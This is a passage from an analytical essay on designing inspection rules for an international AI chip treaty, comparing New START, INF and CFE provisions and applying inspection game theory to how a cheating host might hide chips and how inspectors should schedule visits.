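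A freeze on chip movements would also need to address the roads between buildings. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* exempted vehicles on the roads connecting separate inspection sites within one facility until they reached one of those sites. With the same exemption, a company with several data center buildings a few kilometers apart could keep chips on the road during a freeze.

A ban on opening servers, by contrast, would be a small burden on an honest host. Operators replaced about 0.45 percent of chips a year in the group that Avellar and Grunewald describe. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about one every four days.

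Until the inspection team leader names the site, the host has to prepare everywhere. To be safe, a cheating host with 20 false sites would have to bring back 40,000 chips after every notice and stop whatever they were computing. If each interruption lasted 36 hours, the host would lose 27 days of computing a year over 18 visits, plus the time the chips spent on the road. An honest host would also have to prepare, by covering customers' equipment and briefing escorts. With 18 visits a year among 200 sites, an average site would be inspected once every 11 years but might go on alert 18 times a year.

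### What the point of entry reveals

New START linked each site to one of two points of entry. If the imaginary country did the same, with 100 sites for each, announcing the point of entry would reveal which half of the sites could be inspected on that visit. A cheating host would have to restore 10 false sites instead of 20. With more points of entry, each announcement would reveal more. If a remote data center had its own point of entry, its staff would know about a visit from the start, as the staff of the American missile base in Sicily did under the INF Treaty.

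The link between entry points and sites also divides the country into regions, so a team that has landed in the east cannot decide to visit a site in the west. Inspectors can still give every site an equal chance of being visited by drawing the site from the full list before they announce the flight. If they instead promised nine visits to each region, the host would know after the ninth eastern visit that no more eastern sites would be inspected that year.

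Grouping sites by point of entry as well as size also spreads a small number of visits more thinly. Three size groups and two points of entry make six strata, which take 12 of the inspectors' 18 visits at the minimum of two per stratum. With four points of entry, inspectors would need 24 visits and could no longer estimate the error for each stratum.

Dropping the link between sites and points of entry would solve much of this problem. New START's 24 hours to reach the site would be enough to fly a team across most countries, and the host would pay only for longer domestic trips. A nine-hour limit, like the INF Treaty's, would make it harder to move chips after inspectors named the site but would require nearby airports. Counting inspectors would probably do better with the 24-hour limit and no link, provided that the freeze on moving chips began within an hour. A treaty should also stop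 a host from changing its points of entry at short notice. Under New START, a new point of entry took effect only three months after the host announced it.

Teams can save on flights by visiting a second site on the same trip, but they lose surprise. Under the *Annex*, the leader had to announce a second inspection when naming the first site, but could wait until the end of the paperwork there to name the second. If every earlier step took the full time allowed, that would be about 85 hours after the original notice. A host with false sites could use those hours to prepare the rest of the region, although it would have to leave the missing chips in place until the team went home.

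### One team at a time

New START let each side conduct only one inspection at a time in the other's territory. This would help a host that wants to pass the same chips off as belonging to several sites. With 2,000 chips in reserve, it could fill the gap at any one false site, then send the same chips to the next after the inspectors left. If two teams visited different sites on the same day, it would need 4,000. The CFE Treaty's rule would allow two teams at once, because it sets the limit at two teams or 2 percent of the yearly visits, whichever is greater, and 2 percent of the 30 visits it would permit is less than one.

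Serial numbers make simultaneous visits less necessary. If the register assigns each chip to a site, a chip borrowed from another site will have the wrong number. The host would have to forge the number or move the right chips back. A second team would still help detect forgery, because if inspectors found the same number at two sites on the same day, they would know at least one was false.

A second team would require the host to provide another set of escorts and freeze deliveries at another site. It would also give the host less time to learn from one visit how inspectors work before the next one begins.

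### A site that has had its visit

New START allowed a second Type One visit in the same year at no more than two bases. If a chip treaty were stricter and allowed each site only one visit a year, inspectors could not select with replacement, meaning they could not return a visited site to the list for the next draw. Once visited, a site could not be inspected again until the next year.

A cap of one visit per site per year hardly matters if a country has 200 sites of equal size. After one visit, 17 further draws from the full list would have only an 8 percent chance of picking the same site again. The cap matters much more if inspectors choose sites in proportion to size. In the version of the country where ten sites hold 200,000 chips each, every draw has a 5 percent chance of picking a particular large site. If the year's first visit went there, the chance of at least one more visit that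 year would be 58 percent without the cap and zero with it. With the cap, a host whose site was inspected in January could remove chips from it for the next 11 months without another inspection there.

New START's two repeat visits would reduce this problem if inspectors saved them. While one remains, the host has to treat every visited site as open to another visit. Once inspectors have used both, they can't return to any visited site that year.

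### Dresher's game and the used-up quota

The whole quota has the same weakness, because a host can count visits and knows after the last one that no inspector will come until the next year. Dresher modeled this problem in 1962 as a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a fixed number of periods. In *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) place such models in an early phase of research, mostly about a nuclear test ban, and say that the INF and CFE treaties helped to shape a later phase.

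In the simplest version, the host can cheat at most once, and a visit always exposes cheating in the same period. The inspector receives 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it and 0 if the host never cheats. The host receives the opposite. Suppose one data center faces one visit in a year split into two halves. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each pair of choices in the first half.

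| | Host complies in the first half | Host cheats in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in the first half | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The upper-left entry is −1 because the inspector has used the only visit, so the host can cheat safely in the second half. If the inspector waits and the host complies, the result is 0, because the host knows that a visit will come in the second half and complies again.

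The inspector should choose at random, since the host could exploit any fixed plan. If the inspector visits in the first half with probability *p*, the inspector's average payoff is −*p* if the host complies in that half, and *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if the host cheats. Both equal −1/3 when *p* is 1/3. With a higher *p*, the host would do better to wait for the visit and cheat afterward. With a lower *p*, it would do better to cheat at once. By the same reasoning, the host should cheat in the first half with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the inspector catches the host one time in nine, the host cheats undetected four times in nine, and no violation occurs in the other four.

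The general solution appears in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. With *m* visits over *n* periods and the payoffs above, the inspector's payoff is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

The table applies the solution to one data center over 12 months. It compares the inspector's optimal probability of visiting in the first month with the probability if every month were equally likely.

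| Visits to the site in 12 months | Inspector's payoff | Best chance of a visit in month 1 | Chance if all months are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 15% | 17% |
| 4 | −0.42 | 29% | 33% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% | 50% |

Inspectors should therefore hold visits back a little, because an unused visit deters the host in every month that remains. With a single visit, they should give each of the first 11 months a 1/13 chance and the last month a 2/13 chance. The more the host would suffer if caught, the more weight the last month should get. If exposure only stopped the violation, all months should be equally likely.

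Inspectors can follow this plan without knowing whether the host has already cheated undetected. Von Stengel proves that the best plan depends only on how many visits and periods are left, even if the host can cheat several times, as long as the game ends when inspectors catch the host. This is useful for inspecting AI training, because past training may leave no evidence for a later visit to find.

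Announcing the odds in advance can help further. Inspectors may not want to catch a violation, since a confirmed one could end the treaty. Suppose that catching the host is half as bad for the inspector as missing it. If the inspector keeps the odds private in the two-period game, the host cheats at some point 78 percent of the time. If the inspector publicly commits to a random device with a 1/3 chance of ordering a visit in the first half, the host complies while the visit remains unused and cheats only after an early visit, which happens one time in three. At exactly those odds, the host does equally well whether it cheats or complies in the first half, but the inspector could make complying the better choice by raising the odds slightly.

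The advice to hold back depends on what happens after a violation is discovered. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version in which the game continues after a violation is caught. On each of 20 days, a firm has a truckload of toxic waste that it can dump in a river or dispose of legally, which costs half as much as being caught dumping. An inspector who can watch the river on only one day should choose the first day with probability one half. A data center operator that treated fines as a business expense might resemble this firm. A government that would face sanctions after a confirmed violation is closer to the host in Dresher's game.

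The host may also choose how much to cheat. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* (1990) models a limited number of short-notice visits to one production site, where more cheating brings a larger gain but makes each visit more likely to detect it. An operator deciding how many registered chips to remove faces a similar choice.

Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could set an average frequency of visits instead of a fixed number, and let a public random device decide when they happen. In the two-period game, a coin toss in each half would order one visit a year on average. Visits could not run out, so the host would always face a 50 percent chance of one. Cheating would therefore gain it nothing on average, and the inspector's payoff would rise from −1/3 to 0. But the host might receive two visits or none. For a country, a weekly draw with an average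 of 18 visits a year would usually produce between 11 and 25. Governments that accepted a quota to limit intrusion might insist on a maximum, and then visits could sometimes run out again.

### When to concentrate and when to spread

Dresher's game concerns when to visit, while *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) covers how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of effort between two parties that might cheat, when inspections can miss violations. If each extra hour adds less to the chance of detection than the one before (a concave relationship), the inspector should divide the effort between the parties in a fixed split, but if each extra hour adds more (a convex one), the inspector should spend all of it on one party chosen at random.

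Inspectors are usually more likely to find missing chips if they spread their checks across sites. If one of two sites lacks 1 percent of its chips and inspectors have time to check 200, checking 100 at each site gives a 63 percent chance of finding a missing chip. Checking all 200 at one randomly chosen site gives an 87 percent chance if that site is the one with missing chips, but 43 percent overall.

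Checking what chips have computed, unlike counting them, may require longer visits to fewer sites. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of two sites keeps a false record, and that a team needs most of two weeks to understand an operator's records and repeat parts of a training run. One week at each site might give only a 10 percent chance of exposing the false record. Two weeks at one site might give a 90 percent chance if it is the right site, or 45 percent after allowing for the chance of choosing the wrong one. A treaty that checked both the number of chips and their use would then need a different visiting rule for each.

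Avenhaus and Kilgour also conclude that fixing constraints in advance on how inspectors distribute their effort can cause significant inefficiencies. The military treaties had many such constraints. New START's 24-hour limit on most of a visit would rule out spending two weeks at one site. Its repeat rule would keep inspectors from using all their Type One visits in a country with only a few large data centers. Such limits are meant to protect the host from pressure on one site, and a treaty could do that less wastefully by capping total inspection days per year.

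### Remedies and their cost to the host

The military treaties contain several ways to make a small quota more useful. One is to let the quota grow with the number of sites, as the CFE Treaty's did, which would now give the imaginary country 30 visits a year. The host would be making an open-ended commitment, because a building boom would bring more inspectors every year. The host could also keep the quota down by declaring a group of buildings as one site, as Soviet officers were suspected of doing with their bases. A quota of one visit for every 130,000 chips would give about the same number of visits today and remove the incentive to group buildings.

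Visits to new or closing sites could stay outside the quota, as they did under START I. If the country opened 40 data centers a year, inspectors could check each new entry in the register without using any of their 18 visits. The host would receive about three times as many visits, but it would control the number through its own building plans. The paperwork could follow New START's *Annex*, which gave the host 72 hours after announcing a new facility to send scale diagrams of it. The host also could not usually exclude an area from an inspection site while it was still standing, unless the other side agreed. If only one team were allowed in at a time and each trip took about four days, the 58 visits would take up almost eight months of the year, so the host would probably have to admit two teams at once.

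Restoring canceled visits to the quota would place almost no burden on an honest host. New START restored a visit if the host failed to bring the team to its site in time. In the two-period game, a host that could block the only visit in the first half would be free to cheat in the second, unless the visit were restored so that inspectors could still use it. A chip treaty should also let the team choose the same site again without counting the failed trip toward the repeat cap, since the host already knows which site interested the inspectors.

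Reading serial numbers makes every other rule harder to exploit, because a host cannot cover a shortfall with other chips. New START let the host choose the spot from which inspectors read a missile's number. If a chip's number is inside a server, the host would have to open the server or let inspectors read the number electronically. If checking 100 chips meant shutting down 100 servers of eight chips for half an hour each, the site would lose 400 chip-hours, less than 0.1 percent of a day's computing. The bigger drawback is that a rival would learn from the register exactly which chips the host had and where. Testing a chip's cryptographic key would need special equipment, which the host would want to examine for spying devices. Under the *Annex*, a side had to supply one example of each model of radiation detector before first using it, and the host had up to 30 days to decide whether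 to allow it.

Several countries could pool their visits, as NATO's members did. If five countries each made six random visits to the 200 sites and kept the results to themselves, each would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 false sites. If they coordinated all 30 visits and shared the results, the chance would be 97 percent. The host would receive no extra visits, but more governments would learn about its data centers. Countries would also need a rule for dividing inspectors among hosts. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) is about finding a formal, quantitative basis for such a division, mainly for nuclear safeguards. Pooling would help less in a treaty between only the United States and China, because each host would face one inspecting country.

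Permanent monitors at the ten largest sites would remove the problems of notice and repeat visits for half the country's chips. Like the American inspectors at Votkinsk, they could work at the gate, counting chips as they enter and leave. They could not tell what the chips were computing without sensors or access to records. The 18 quota visits could then go to the other 190 sites. If a tenth of the declarations in each group were false, ten visits to the 40 medium sites would raise the chance of finding at least one false declaration there from 43 to 70 percent, and eight visits to the 150 small sites would raise it from 27 to 58 percent.

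This is also the most intrusive remedy. With teams of 30, as at Votkinsk, the host would have 300 foreign monitors living beside its most valuable data centers. If it spent as much on communications security at each site as the United States reportedly did near the Soviet post in Utah, the total would be about $1 billion. The host would also have to inspect the monitors' incoming equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* of START I required an itemized inventory of monitoring equipment and let the host examine the cargo at the point of entry. A government might accept this at a few commercial sites but refuse it at any data center that served its armed forces.
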